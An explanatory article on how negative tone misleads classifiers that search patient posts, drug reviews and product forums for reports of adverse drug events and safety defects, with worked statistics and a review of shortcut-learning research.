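# Sentiment as a shortcut in detecting reports of harm: how negative tone misleads text classifiers, and how to test for it

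## Background: finding reports of harm in text

An adverse drug event (ADE) is a harmful effect of taking a medicine, such as nausea, a rash or a racing heart. Patients describe these effects in forum posts, tweets and drug reviews, and since about 2010 researchers have built programs that search such text for ADEs. Most of these programs are classifiers, which sort texts into categories, usually after training on examples that people have labelled by hand.

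People who report harm often sound unhappy, so a classifier trained this way can score well by reacting to unhappy wording, whether or not the text reports harm. Such a classifier will tend to miss side effects that a patient mentions cheerfully or gratefully, and to raise false alarms over complaints about the price or the queue at the pharmacy. Programs that search customer reviews for dangerous product faults can make the same error.

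### Why anyone searches posts for side effects

Clinical trials test a drug before approval, but some harms appear only after long use, in combination with other drugs, or in people the trials left out, such as children and pregnant women. Korkontzelos, Nikfarjam and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of the effect of sentiment analysis on extracting adverse drug reactions*, give this as the reason for monitoring drugs after approval. Much of that monitoring relies on spontaneous reports, which patients and health workers send voluntarily to a regulator, in Britain through the Yellow Card Scheme. But Korkontzelos and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of adverse drug reactions (ADRs, the usual term in older papers) go unreported.

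The estimate comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which gathered 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies had looked for reactions intensively, which made it possible to work out what share never reached the official system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. In studies of particular pairs of a drug and a serious reaction, the median was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian case in which the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years. These figures are old, and *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* still describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown and relies on an estimate from 2006, so "over 90%" is best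 read as a rough estimate.

Patients have ordinary reasons for not reporting adverse drug events. *Detecting Adverse Drug Events in Social Media* (Guellil, Berrachedi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 studies, mentions that many people do not know the reporting systems or find their terminology hard to follow. The same people may well describe their symptoms on a forum.

*Self-Reported Side Effects of Semaglutide and Tirzepatide in Online Communities* (Sehgal, Tronieri and colleagues, 2026) shows what a search of such posts can add. Sehgal and colleagues started from 410,198 Reddit posts that mention either of these drugs for diabetes and weight loss, and used classifiers built on GPT models to find people who said they were taking one. Of the 67,008 users they found, 43.5% described at least one side effect. Nausea was the most common, as the trials would suggest. But nearly 4% of the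 users with side effects described reproductive symptoms, chiefly menstrual changes, which Sehgal and colleagues count among the effects not previously reported for these drugs. They caution that nobody asked the users for a complete list of symptoms, that people in distress may post more than people who feel fine, and that weight loss itself might explain some of the complaints. The posts therefore suggest hypotheses that other data have to confirm.

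Researchers disagree about whether searching social media for reports of harm is worthwhile. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Golder, O'Connor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 60 studies that compared social media with another source. Most favoured social media as a supplement, and some found new effects there or found known ones earlier. But the WEB-RADR project concluded that detecting safety signals in Twitter and Facebook "performs poorly" and should not displace other work. Many of the reviewed studies also found that the events reported on social media were less serious than those from other sources. This matters for tone because mild side effects are the easiest for a patient to mention in a good mood.

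Regulators' guidance now covers newer sources of reports, such as social media. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) came into effect on 18 March 2026, and the FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data*, the American version, clarifies the use of these sources. According to training material from the ICH, the international council behind the guideline, companies should regularly screen the digital platforms under their own responsibility, such as their product websites. The material treats platforms that belong to others as separate cases, so the duty does not extend to screening all of Reddit.

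### The task

In the simplest form of the task, a classifier labels a post "ADE" if the post reports an adverse drug event and "no ADE" if it does not. Guellil and colleagues describe this as the first screening stage. Later stages pick out the words that name the effect and match them to a standard medical vocabulary, and at some point a person reads what the program has flagged.

In *An Assessment of Mentions of Adverse Drug Events on Social Media*, Yu and Vydiswaran (2022) began with 28.8 million tweets. Filtering by a list of drug names left 34,536, of which their classifier flagged 1,544 as reporting an ADE. They dropped 603 tweets whose only drug word was "caffeine" (mostly referring to coffee) or "vitamin", and analysed the remaining 941 by hand. *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026) evaluates a similar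 way of sharing the work between a model and human reviewers, applied to skin reactions described in hospital clinical notes.

In such a system, a false alarm takes up a minute of a reviewer's time, but a missed report goes unnoticed because the reviewer sees only what the classifier has flagged.

Two kinds of program are used today to find reports of harm in text. A fine-tuned classifier is a language model that was first trained on a large body of general text and then on labelled examples of one task. A prompted model is a large language model that classifies text by following written instructions, without training on the task.

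### Harm, welcome, opinion and tone

One of the tweets that Korkontzelos and colleagues studied reads "just woke up from a 14 hour nap thank u Fluoxetine". Fluoxetine is an antidepressant. Two expert annotators labelled each post independently, and the study kept only posts on which they fully agreed. In this one, they marked "14 hour nap" as an adverse drug reaction (ADR). The paper includes the tweet in its error analysis because the program failed to find this reaction. A reader can ask four different questions about the tweet and get a different answer to each.

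Nobody knows for certain whether fluoxetine harmed the writer of the tweet, because no doctor examined them and people sleep for 14 hours for many reasons. Drug safety specialists distinguish an adverse *event*, which follows a drug but may not result from it, from an adverse *reaction*, which the drug is presumed to have caused, and Yu and Vydiswaran warn against using the terms interchangeably. Labels on posts follow a looser rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates* (MacPhail, Harbecke and colleagues, 2024) uses data in which an effect that follows a drug counts as an adverse drug event (ADE) if the patient connects the two. The label therefore records what the patient reports, not whether the drug caused the effect. In the fluoxetine tweet, the friendly words "thank u" are the evidence that the patient connects the effect to the drug.

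The label also depends on whether the patient welcomed the effect. Under the labelling rules for these data, an unplanned effect that the patient welcomes is a *beneficial effect*, not an ADE. For example, doctors prescribe beta blockers mainly for high blood pressure, but the drugs can also relieve chest pain. Weight loss may please one patient and alarm another who is already underweight. If the writer of the tweet had been sleepless for a month and was glad of the nap, "no ADE" would be the right label. The annotators had a "beneficial effect" category but did not use it for this tweet.

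A patient's opinion of a drug is also separate from whether it caused a side effect. In another tweet from the same study, the writer credits the antidepressant Effexor with keeping their anxiety under control but complains that their heart rate needs to come down. A star rating would capture the writer's overall opinion but reveal little about whether a side effect had occurred.

*Tone*, or sentiment, is how positive or negative the wording of a text is, whatever facts it reports. The fluoxetine tweet has a positive tone because people normally say "thank u" when they are pleased. Korkontzelos and colleagues define sentiment as the opinion a text expresses. They read the thanks as ironic, so the tweet is negative by their definition. The narrower definition, based on wording, is more useful here because a program that has learned to associate "thank" with contentment will respond to the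 word whether or not the writer meant it.

The label depends on the harm and on whether the patient welcomed it, not on opinion or tone, although these often agree with the label. With the annotators' label, the tweet is a *favourable report*, meaning a text that reports a real harm in a positive, grateful or cheerful tone. It is a slightly awkward example, because a reader who thinks the patient is sincerely thankful for the nap has reason to change the label too. Testing the effect of tone alone requires examples in which the wording changes but the harm stays beyond doubt.

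### Scoring a classifier when harm is rare

Few posts that mention a drug report an ADE. Of the 28,468 tweets that MacPhail and colleagues assembled, 8.75% did. In the three sets of tweets that Yu and Vydiswaran used, the counts were 2,362 of 24,700 (9.6%), 194 of 4,759 (4.1%) and 645 of 34,369 (1.9%).

Suppose that 80 of 1,000 posts report an ADE, and that a classifier flags 75 posts, 54 of them correctly.

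| | Flagged "ADE" | Marked "no ADE" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post reports an ADE | 54 | 26 | 80 |
| Post reports none | 21 | 899 | 920 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged posts that really report an ADE: 54 / 75 = 0.72. *Recall* is the share of real ADE reports that the classifier finds: 54 / 80 = 0.675. The *F1 score* combines the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

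which comes to about 0.70 here. The formula gives a low result if either part is low, so a classifier cannot earn a good F1 by flagging everything, or by flagging only the two or three most blatant posts.

*Accuracy*, the share of all answers that are right, is far higher, at (54 + 899) / 1,000, or 95.3%. But it mostly measures how well a program recognises posts that don't report an ADE, because most posts don't. A program that always answered "no ADE" would reach 92% without finding any side effects, and 98% on whichever of Yu and Vydiswaran's three sets has the fewest ADEs per post. Google's machine learning course gives a similar example, in which a category is so rare that a useless model scores 99%.

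The figures in the table are invented but close to real ones. MacPhail and colleagues fine-tuned two models, which reached F1 scores of 0.698 and 0.700 on the ADE posts and 0.972 on the rest. Prompted models can have the same gap between precision and recall. The prompted model in *AskGLP1* (2026) had a task that sounds easier, finding posts that describe someone's experience with a drug. On 200 posts, it reached a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.69, which means it missed about three in ten of the posts it was meant to find.

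### Shortcuts, and why ordinary tests overlook them

None of these scores shows how a classifier arrives at its answers. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not what makes the label true. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of beer reviews. Professional critics write more formally than casual drinkers and give lower ratings, so a model trained on reviews from both groups may predict a low rating for a formal review even when the critic loved the beer. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and fails where the correlation does not hold. For side effects, the suspected spurious correlation is between negative tone and the label "ADE".

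Developers usually evaluate a classifier on a *held-out test set*, a set of labelled examples from the same source as the training data that they keep aside until the end. This helps detect a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it does little to detect shortcuts, because a link that holds in the training data will usually hold in the test data too, so the shortcut will still give right answers.

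Zhou and colleagues deliberately linked a word to a label to test how much such a link can inflate a classifier's score. They took texts labelled by emotion and added the word "honestly" to every excited text, to no neutral ones, and to some of those in between. BERT, a small language model from 2018, then scored 91% on test texts with the same pattern but only 20% on texts with the pattern reversed.

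A classifier's reliance on tone can go unnoticed even when nobody has planted it in the data, because favourable reports of harm are so scarce. MacPhail and colleagues had annotators check 1,000 tweets from their data and found only one that reported an ADE in a positive tone, so they wrote their own test sentences from templates. One tweet is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but taken at face value, it would mean about one favourable report among the 80 ADEs in the table above. With everything else equal, a classifier would have a recall of 0.675 if it found that post and 0.6625 if it missed it.

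## When negative tone goes with harm, and when it does not

Developers at first welcomed the link between negative wording and side effects. Several research groups added information about tone to their programs and measured whether the programs then found side effects more reliably. If tone and harm are closely linked, the improvement should be large.

### Programs that used tone on purpose

Korkontzelos and colleagues started from ADRMine, an existing program that labels each word in a post as part of an ADR, part of an *indication* (the condition the drug treats) or neither. They counted beneficial effects as indications. They expected patients to write negatively about ADRs and neutrally or positively about indications and benefits, so sentiment information should help the program tell them apart. In the tweet about Effexor, for instance, the final "ugh" is about the racing heart, not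 the anxiety that the drug relieved.

ADRMine already used 17 features of each word, such as its neighbours and whether it appeared in a list of known side effects. Korkontzelos and colleagues added 49 more, which they borrowed from successful sentiment-analysis programs. Some of these came from *sentiment lexicons*, lists that give words a positive or negative score. People had compiled three of the five lexicons by hand. Software had built the other two from tweets with an obvious sign of mood, such as the hashtag #terrible or a smiling emoticon. In the lexicon based on hashtags, the score of a word *w* is

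score(*w*) = PMI(*w*, positive) − PMI(*w*, negative).

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how many times as often a word occurs in tweets of a given kind as chance would predict. A word equally common in positive and negative tweets scores zero.

Many of the added features did not measure sentiment. They included sequences of words, sequences of three to five characters, and clusters of similarly spelled words. Sentiment-analysis programs use such features, but the features also carry other kinds of information. For example, character sequences can help a program recognise "nausia" as a misspelling of "nausea".

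Korkontzelos and colleagues divided their posts into ten parts, trained the program on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this many times with different divisions. The table shows the average F1 scores, as percentages, for Twitter and the health forum DailyStrength.

| Features | Twitter | DailyStrength |
|---|---|---|
| ADRMine alone | 66.91 | 79.57 |
| With all five sentiment lexicons | 67.88 | 79.40 |
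| With word sequences | 67.07 | 80.03 |
| With character sequences | 68.39 | 79.87 |
| With all the features from sentiment analysis | 69.18 | 80.14 |

The full feature set raised F1 by 2.27 points on Twitter and 0.57 on DailyStrength. The lexicons, the only features in the set that score words for sentiment, added 0.97 points on Twitter and nothing on DailyStrength. Character sequences improved the program more than all five lexicons together, so tone contributed less than the overall improvement suggests.

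Korkontzelos and colleagues also counted errors on a single fixed set of test posts. On Twitter, the program with all the new features wrongly marked an ADR in ordinary text 41 times, down from 50. On DailyStrength, adding only the lexicon based on emoticons reduced the number from 44 to 40. But the features barely helped the program tell ADRs from indications, which was the distinction that had motivated the experiment. It mistook 7 indications for ADRs on Twitter, up from 6, and 44 on DailyStrength, down from 45. ADRs mistaken for indications fell from 38 to 34 on DailyStrength, which Korkontzelos and colleagues count in favour of their hypothesis, though the difference is four mentions. On the same DailyStrength posts, the full set of sentiment-analysis features lowered F1 from 82.18 to 80.44.

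They suggest that tone helped more on Twitter because tweets are short and leave much unsaid. People on a health forum describe their medication in more detail, so a program has less need for indirect clues.

Instead of using word lists, Alhuzali and Ananiadou (2019), in *Improving classification of Adverse Drug Reactions through Using Sentiment Analysis*, first trained a neural network to classify 50,000 tweets about current affairs as positive, negative or neutral. They then replaced its final layer, which predicted sentiment, with one that predicted whether a post reported an adverse drug reaction, and continued training on posts about drugs. The sentiment training raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.82 on Twitter and from 0.90 to 0.92 on DailyStrength, compared with the same network without it.

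They attribute this to people complaining about drugs in much the same words they use to complain about anything else. In one of their examples, a Twitter user hates how the stimulant Vyvanse makes them overthink and get angry, and neither "hate" nor "angry" is a medical term. They also found that the training tweets about drugs contained 56.5% of the words in the Twitter test set, while the tweets about current affairs contained 74.2%.

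The network may have improved simply because it was trained on 50,000 more tweets, whatever their labels, which would explain that overlap equally well. One could check this by training another copy on the same tweets with labels unrelated to sentiment, such as topic, and measuring how much of the improvement remained. Alhuzali and Ananiadou did not run this control, but they did test BERT, which had been trained on a large body of general text without sentiment labels. It also reached 0.82 on Twitter. On DailyStrength it reached 0.89, slightly below even the network trained without the sentiment stage. The Twitter result suggests that training on general text can replace training on sentiment, but the DailyStrength result does not support this.

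The test sets were small, with 428 tweets and 758 forum posts. About 55% of the tweets and 70% of the forum posts reported an ADR, compared with less than 10% in the collections of tweets described earlier. A program that flagged every forum post would have an F1 of 0.83 for the ADR class. Differences of 0.02 or 0.03 are hard to interpret under these conditions.

The network correctly flagged a post that Korkontzelos and colleagues' program had missed, in which the writer begins with "loved it" and then complains that they could not be woken at night. So the first stage did not simply teach the network that positive words indicate no harm.

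In a third experiment with a similar aim, *Adverse Drug Reaction Related Post Detecting Using Sentiment Feature* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) used 1,814 posts from WebMD's diabetes community, which two experts had labelled. A classifier that used words, short phrases and medical vocabularies reached an F1 of 76.7% on the posts with an adverse drug reaction. Adding scores for negative wording from the SentiWordNet lexicon raised this to 79.0%. Discarding features only weakly associated with the label then raised F1 to 83.4%, a gain almost twice as large as the one from adding sentiment.

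They chose which features to keep with the chi-squared statistic. Suppose that *a* posts with an ADR contain a certain word and *c* do not, while *b* posts without an ADR contain it and *d* do not. With *n* posts in all,

χ² = *n*(*ad* − *bc*)² / ((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

The χ² statistic is zero if a word is equally common in both groups, and it grows as the gap between the two frequencies widens. If "ugh" occurred in 30 of 100 posts with an adverse drug reaction and 10 of 100 posts without one, its χ² would be 12.5. "Nausea" would get the same score with the same counts, so the statistic cannot distinguish a word that names a harm from one that only expresses annoyance. A classifier trained on labels has the same problem.

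### Tone in recent posts and reviews

All these systems date from before 2020, and developers of language models no longer need to supply sentiment scores by hand. But patients still tend to sound unhappy when they mention side effects. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Analysis of Statin Therapy Discussions and Sentiment*, measured this in 5,328 Reddit posts and comments about statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. They had GPT-4.1 label each one for overall sentiment, sentiment towards statins, any mention of side effects, and other details such as whether the writer had stopped taking the drug.

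Side effects came up in 31.9% of the discussions. Mentioning them multiplied the odds of negative sentiment towards statins by 3.42, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 to 4.05, after adjustment for other differences such as the type of community. (The odds are the probability that something is so, divided by the probability that it is not.)

Tone would be a poor detector of side-effect reports even with an odds ratio of 3.42. Liu and Liu classed 25.2% of all the discussions as negative towards statins. If the adjusted ratio also held for the raw counts, which can only be roughly true, about 42% of the discussions that mention side effects would be negative, against 17% of the rest. A program that flagged every negative discussion would then have a recall of about 0.42, so it would miss more than half of the discussions that mention side effects. Its precision would be about 0.53, which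 is better than guessing, since 32% of all the discussions mention side effects.

Tone also varied widely between communities. In r/AskDocs, where people ask doctors questions, 77.3% of the discussions were negative overall, compared with 9.1% in r/Biohackers, which Liu and Liu class as a lifestyle forum. Writing in a medical-advice community multiplied the odds of negative sentiment towards statins by 2.76, even after adjustment for side effects. Worried people go to r/AskDocs, and they presumably sound worried there whether or not a drug has harmed them.

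These figures probably overstate how closely tone and harm are linked. GPT-4.1 assigned both labels from the same text, so a mention of muscle pain may itself have pushed the sentiment label towards "negative". Two reviewers checked a sample of 50 discussions and rated the labels' accuracy at 4.67 out of 5 on average, but the remaining errors could still lean in the same direction. "Mentions side effects" is also a wider category than "reports an ADE", because it can include people who only fear side effects. Liu and Liu add that Reddit's search may favour more emotional discussions.

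This problem is not limited to GPT-4.1. Words for harm are themselves negative. Any measure of tone that counts "pain" as a negative word therefore partly measures harm, so it correlates with harm even among patients who describe their pain calmly.

The star rating on a drug review seems a reasonable measure of its tone, and it does not depend on counting words. In *Public Perception of Health Care Before, During, and After COVID-19*, a researcher labelled the tone of 300 reviews of health services by hand, and the labels agreed closely with the stars. The kappa was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

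A rating works much less well as a measure of harm. Drugs.com asks reviewers for a single number from 1 to 10 that takes into account "the benefits, side effects, and ease of use", according to *Understanding Patient Perceptions of Bacterial Vaginosis Treatments*.

*Research on daily medication and drug efficacy evaluation for chronic diseases* examined reviews of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The 32% of users who gave it one point out of five mainly complained of severe side effects such as a cough, or of blood pressure that remained poorly controlled, which is not a side effect. The 29% who gave four or five points mostly praised the drug but typically also mentioned mild or manageable side effects. Tone here seems to depend on how severe a side effect was and whether the patient thought it worth bearing, rather than on whether there was one.

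The frequency of favourable reports therefore depends on where one looks. MacPhail and colleagues' annotators found one in 1,000 tweets, but they might have found many more in reviews. *Insights on the Side Effects of Female Contraceptive Products* found that, of 19,506 reviews of contraceptives on Drugs.com, 20.0% gave the product 10 out of 10, the most common rating, and 15.3% gave it 1, the next most common. A program that assumed satisfied reviewers were unharmed would skip many reviews that may mention side effects.

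### Car faults and the failure of sentiment lexicons

Companies that look for faulty products have long used sentiment analysis to find complaints. Abrahams, Jiao and colleagues (2012), in *Vehicle defect discovery from social media*, tested whether it also finds defects. From each of three forums, for owners of Hondas, Toyotas and Chevrolets, they took the 1,500 discussion threads that most often named parts mentioned in official safety complaints.

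Three automotive engineering students, two graduate and one undergraduate, then read all 4,500 threads. They separated safety defects, such as a sticking accelerator, from performance defects, such as a broken radio, and from threads that reported no defect. The task required engineering students because laypeople had struggled with it in a pilot study. To decide whether a worn-out alternator is a defect, for example, a reader has to know how long one should last. Two of the students labelled the Honda and Toyota threads independently after agreeing on common rules, and their labels matched closely, with a kappa of 0.90 for the three categories.

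Abrahams and colleagues counted positive and negative words with the Harvard General Inquirer, a general-purpose dictionary. The table gives the averages per thousand words.

| | Safety-critical | Not safety-critical | Defect | No defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative words | 26.7 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 27.2 |
| Positive words | 32.6 | 29.7 | 30.7 | 29.9 |

Negative words were about as common in safety-critical threads as in the others. The only statistically significant difference in the table is that safety-critical threads contained more positive words. A program that ranked these threads by their negative words would find dangerous faults no better than one that picked threads at random.

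One of the paper's examples helps explain why. A driver writes that a light works as a running light but not as a brake light, and asks whether anyone knows the cause. The post contains six words that the dictionary lists as positive, all of them "light" or "lights", and two that it lists as negative, "problem" and "hit" (as in hitting the brakes).

This single error may account for much of the difference in positive words. The safety-critical threads averaged 554 words and had 2.9 more positive words per thousand, or between one and two extra per thread. One or two mentions of a light would account for that. Abrahams and colleagues had also selected threads that mentioned car parts frequently, so there were many opportunities for such errors.

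The opposite error also occurs, when negative words appear in a text that reports no defect. In one such thread, a driver jokes about having once hit someone and then describes running into the back of another car. The dictionary marks "hit", "screaming", "slams" and "damage" as negative, though the driver mentions damage only to say that neither car had any. A list of single words doesn't account for a nearby "no" or "neither", or for the subject under discussion. Loughran and McDonald had already found the same problem in finance, where general lists of negative words worked poorly on company reports.

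But better word lists would not entirely solve the problem. Abrahams and colleagues also used OpinionFinder, a program that judges phrases in context and treats "not ugly" as positive. It classed 18% of the expressions in defect threads as negative, against 20% in threads without a defect. The difference is small but significant, and the defect threads were again, unexpectedly, less negative.

This is partly because how much a fault annoys people may have little to do with how dangerous it is. Abrahams and colleagues found that drivers wrote negatively about faults such as failed air conditioning, which don't threaten anyone's safety. Someone with a serious fault may just want to know how to fix it. One safety defect in the study's data is a speedometer stuck at zero, which could leave a driver unaware of their speed. The writer says in a flat tone that they don't know how to get it working,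 and a reply suggests checking the fuses and wiring.

Replies like this one also complicate the averages, which cover whole threads, typically eight posts from five people. Opening posts had 45 negative and 52 positive words per thousand, far more of both than the threads as a whole. Advice from other drivers may therefore have diluted the tone of the person with the faulty car.

The study is good evidence against searching car forums by counting emotional words. It is weaker evidence about how drivers feel when they report a dangerous fault, and it does not show that they feel positive.

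### Danger terms

Abrahams and colleagues proposed looking for words that are typical of defects instead, which they called "smoke words". *Danger terms* is a plainer name. To find them, they compared how often each word occurred in threads with and without a defect:

weight = (frequency in defect threads + 0.001) / (frequency in other threads + 0.001).

The small constant prevents division by zero when a word never appears in the other threads. A weight well above 1 marks a word as typical of defects. They made a second list for safety defects in the same way. To avoid words tied to one manufacturer, they kept only those that stood out in both the Honda and the Toyota threads.

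Words from the defect list made up 91 of every thousand words in defect threads and 60 of every thousand in other threads. The χ² for association with the experts' safety-defect labels was 379.8 for the danger terms and 22.0 for positive words from the Harvard dictionary.

That comparison favors the danger terms, because Abrahams and colleagues chose them from the same threads they used to calculate it. The Chevrolet threads, which they had held back, provide a fairer test. On those threads, the χ² was 111.1 for safety defects and 54.6 for defects in general, both still highly significant. The statistic grows with the amount of data, and there were half as many Chevrolet threads, so equally strong associations would have given about 190 and 354. The terms for safety defects therefore kept much of their strength on a new make of car, while those for defects in general lost most of theirs.

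The same group later reached a similar conclusion from posts about both cars and consumer electronics. In *An Integrated Text Analytic Framework for Product Defect Discovery*, Abrahams, Fan and colleagues (2015) found that distinctive terms and the names of product features were strong indicators of a defect, but sentiment was not.

### Toys and baby cribs

The group then turned from forum threads to customer reviews of children's products, where missing a report can have serious consequences. Virginia Tech's *Researchers mine online consumer reviews to identify unsafe toys* (2015) cites an official estimate of 256,700 toy-related injuries treated in the United States in 2013. Gruss, Abrahams and colleagues (2016) compiled lists of danger terms for toys in *Toy Safety Surveillance from Online Reviews*. The terms were significant indicators of safety concerns, and the lists had little in common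 with sentiment dictionaries. Sentiment analysis might raise false alarms on such reviews, since parents may also write angrily about late deliveries and missing batteries.

But only 39% of the 400 toy reviews that the danger terms ranked highest concerned a safety issue. *Auto-Detection of Safety Issues in Baby Products* (2018) notes that this falls short of the 50% benchmark that agents of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission had set, and criticises the reliance on single words, which lose the context of the sentence. For example, a child can scream in pain or with delight, and only the first is a reason to inspect the toy. Danger terms are also only correlated with harm, so a program that relies on them can go wrong wherever people use the same words about something harmless.

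Sentiment worked better for baby cribs than it had for cars. In *Social media analytics for quality surveillance and safety hazard detection*, Mummalaneni, Gruss and colleagues (2018) judged it useful for finding defects in online reviews. But their danger terms improved precision by 59% and recall by 60% over the best sentiment method. These improvements are relative, so a precision of 0.30, for example, would become 0.48. Terms chosen for cribs also worked better than general ones.

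Tone can still help a program that already has good danger terms. *Automated extraction of product feedback from online reviews* (2019), a Virginia Tech dissertation, describes a method for choosing these terms automatically, which outperformed lists curated by people. Adding customers' star ratings further improved the detection of safety hazards.

Sentiment was somewhat useful for cribs but not for cars, and the kind of text may explain why. Reviewers judge a product, and a parent whose crib has collapsed will probably rate it poorly. People who post about a car on a forum are often asking other owners for help, and they don't need to say whether they like the car. None of these studies compared reviews and forum threads about the same product, so this explanation is a guess. The studies also used different methods, and a word such as "light" is more likely to mislead a sentiment measure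 in a discussion of brakes than in a crib review.

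## How training turns a correlation into a shortcut

Training determines how much weight a classifier gives to negative tone. The more weight it gives, the more the loose link between tone and side effects misleads it.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled posts, of which 900 report an ADE. Of these 900, 80% are negative in tone, compared with 25% of the other 9,100. These numbers are made up, and the link between negative tone and ADE reports is rather stronger here than it was in the Reddit discussions of statins.

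| | Negative tone | Any other tone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post reports an ADE | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Post reports none | 2,275 | 6,825 | 9,100 |
| Total | 2,995 | 7,005 | 10,000 |

A negative post has a 24.0% chance (720 / 2,995) of reporting an ADE, and any other post has a 2.6% chance (180 / 7,005). Someone who didn't know the tone would have to estimate 9% for every post.

Many classifiers combine evidence by adding *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. Before anything is known about a post, its log-odds are ln(900 / 9,100) = −2.31. Tone then adds one of two weights:

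negative tone: ln(0.80 / 0.25) = +1.16

any other tone: ln(0.20 / 0.75) = −1.32

For a negative post the sum is −1.15, which converts back to 24.0%.

If the classifier flags posts with a chance above 50%, it will never flag one on tone alone. Tone matters when the other evidence leaves some doubt. Suppose a post contains a phrase, such as "heart racing", that is 12 times as common in ADE posts as in the rest. The phrase adds ln 12 = 2.48 to the log-odds. In a negative post the total is then 1.33, or 79%, and the classifier flags it. In a cheerful post the total is −1.15, or 24%, and the classifier does not flag it. A negative post with no such phrase gets the same 24%.

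Adding the weights is correct only if the phrase and the tone are unrelated within each group of posts. They are somewhat related, because words for harm are negative. A neural network can also learn combinations of features that a simple sum leaves out, so its weights will not match these exactly.

### Why training gives tone any weight

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its average error on the labelled examples. A common measure of error for one post is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gave to the right label. In the example, a classifier that assigns every post a 9% probability of reporting harm has an average error of 0.303. One that assigns 24.0% to negative posts and 2.6% to the rest has an average error of 0.249, which is 18% lower. Like the chi-squared statistic, this measure doesn't distinguish an improvement that comes from tone from one that comes from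 recognising a symptom.

Tone helps a classifier only to the extent that the classifier still fails to recognise harm from what a post says. Tone is therefore most useful early in training, when the classifier recognises very little harm.

What a classifier learns early can affect what it learns later. With the error measure above, each example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − *p*, so an example with *p* = 0.5 has 50 times the effect of one with *p* = 0.99. Once the classifier can use an easy feature to get most examples right with high confidence, those examples have almost no further effect, and only the exceptions still move it towards a better rule.

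*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that training can turn a correlation into a shortcut in a small neural network. The inputs are long lists of +1s and −1s. The true label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry predicts the label by itself. The third entry has no bearing on the true rule but agrees with the label in most examples. The network learns the third entry first, and exponentially fast. It then answers most examples correctly and confidently, learning slows, and the true rule remains suppressed.

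When almost no training examples contradict the shortcut, the network classifies nearly all examples that fit it correctly and nearly all others incorrectly. This happens even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule if the third entry were uninformative. Recognising an ADE similarly requires combining facts, such as who took the drug and what happened afterwards, while a single word can reveal the tone.

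The proof covers only that extreme case. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when a fixed share of the examples contradicts the shortcut, the network also eventually learns the true rule, but without forgetting the shortcut. The invented posts are closer to this milder case, because tone is misleading in 2,455 of them, or about a quarter (the 180 ADE posts that don't sound negative and the 2,275 negative posts without an ADE). If the result carries over to language models, a classifier trained on these posts would learn to recognise harm but still use tone.

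A model may favor a feature that is easy to extract over one that predicts the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls a feature's ease of extraction its availability and how well it predicts the label its predictivity, and describes experiments that vary the two separately. Neural networks relied on highly available features more than was statistically optimal, sometimes at the expense of more predictive ones. These experiments used images and lists of numbers, not text. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label rose, so the two properties are not independent.

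*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) offers a more hopeful theoretical result. Developers usually train on small random batches of examples, and in the paper's mathematical model this randomness favours the features that are strictly correct, while training on the whole dataset at once favours shortcuts. But LaBonte and Muthukumar's network still learned the shortcut when trained on random batches, although those batches were large. Both analyses simplify a great deal, and neither can predict how much weight a particular language model will give to tone.

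### Why a held-out test set doesn't reveal it

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Sorting the pictures by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would give the same answers, even on a held-out test set. The network had learned to use position, and when position no longer matched the label, it did no better than guessing.

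Something similar would happen with the invented posts. A held-out set of 1,000 would contain about 90 ADE posts, 72 of them negative. A classifier that found all 72 but missed the other 18 would have a recall of 0.80, which might satisfy a developer. A second classifier that recognised symptoms equally well but ignored tone would probably score lower, so the developer would choose the first. Choosing models by their held-out scores can therefore make the problem worse.

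Collecting more posts from the same source does not help either. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked out what happens when the people who create a dataset tend to discard one kind of example. Suppose that half of all examples have each label, and that some feature is equally common under both. If people discard a fraction *r* of the examples that combine this feature with one of the labels, the share of the feature's remaining examples with the other label is

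1 / (2 − *r*).

Gardner and colleagues were considering annotators and other dataset authors, but the same calculation applies to patients who decide not to post. If half of the cheerful people with a side effect never mentioned it, *r* would be 0.5, and two-thirds of the cheerful posts in an otherwise balanced collection would report no ADE. Collecting more posts would leave that share unchanged and make the false link statistically more certain.

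They also found that weak links between words and labels can influence a model. In one dataset of sentence pairs, where the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near" were somewhat more common with some labels than with others. When the input was a single word, the words with the strongest statistical link to a label raised its probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than weakly linked words did. On a second dataset, with a different model, the difference was only 2 points.

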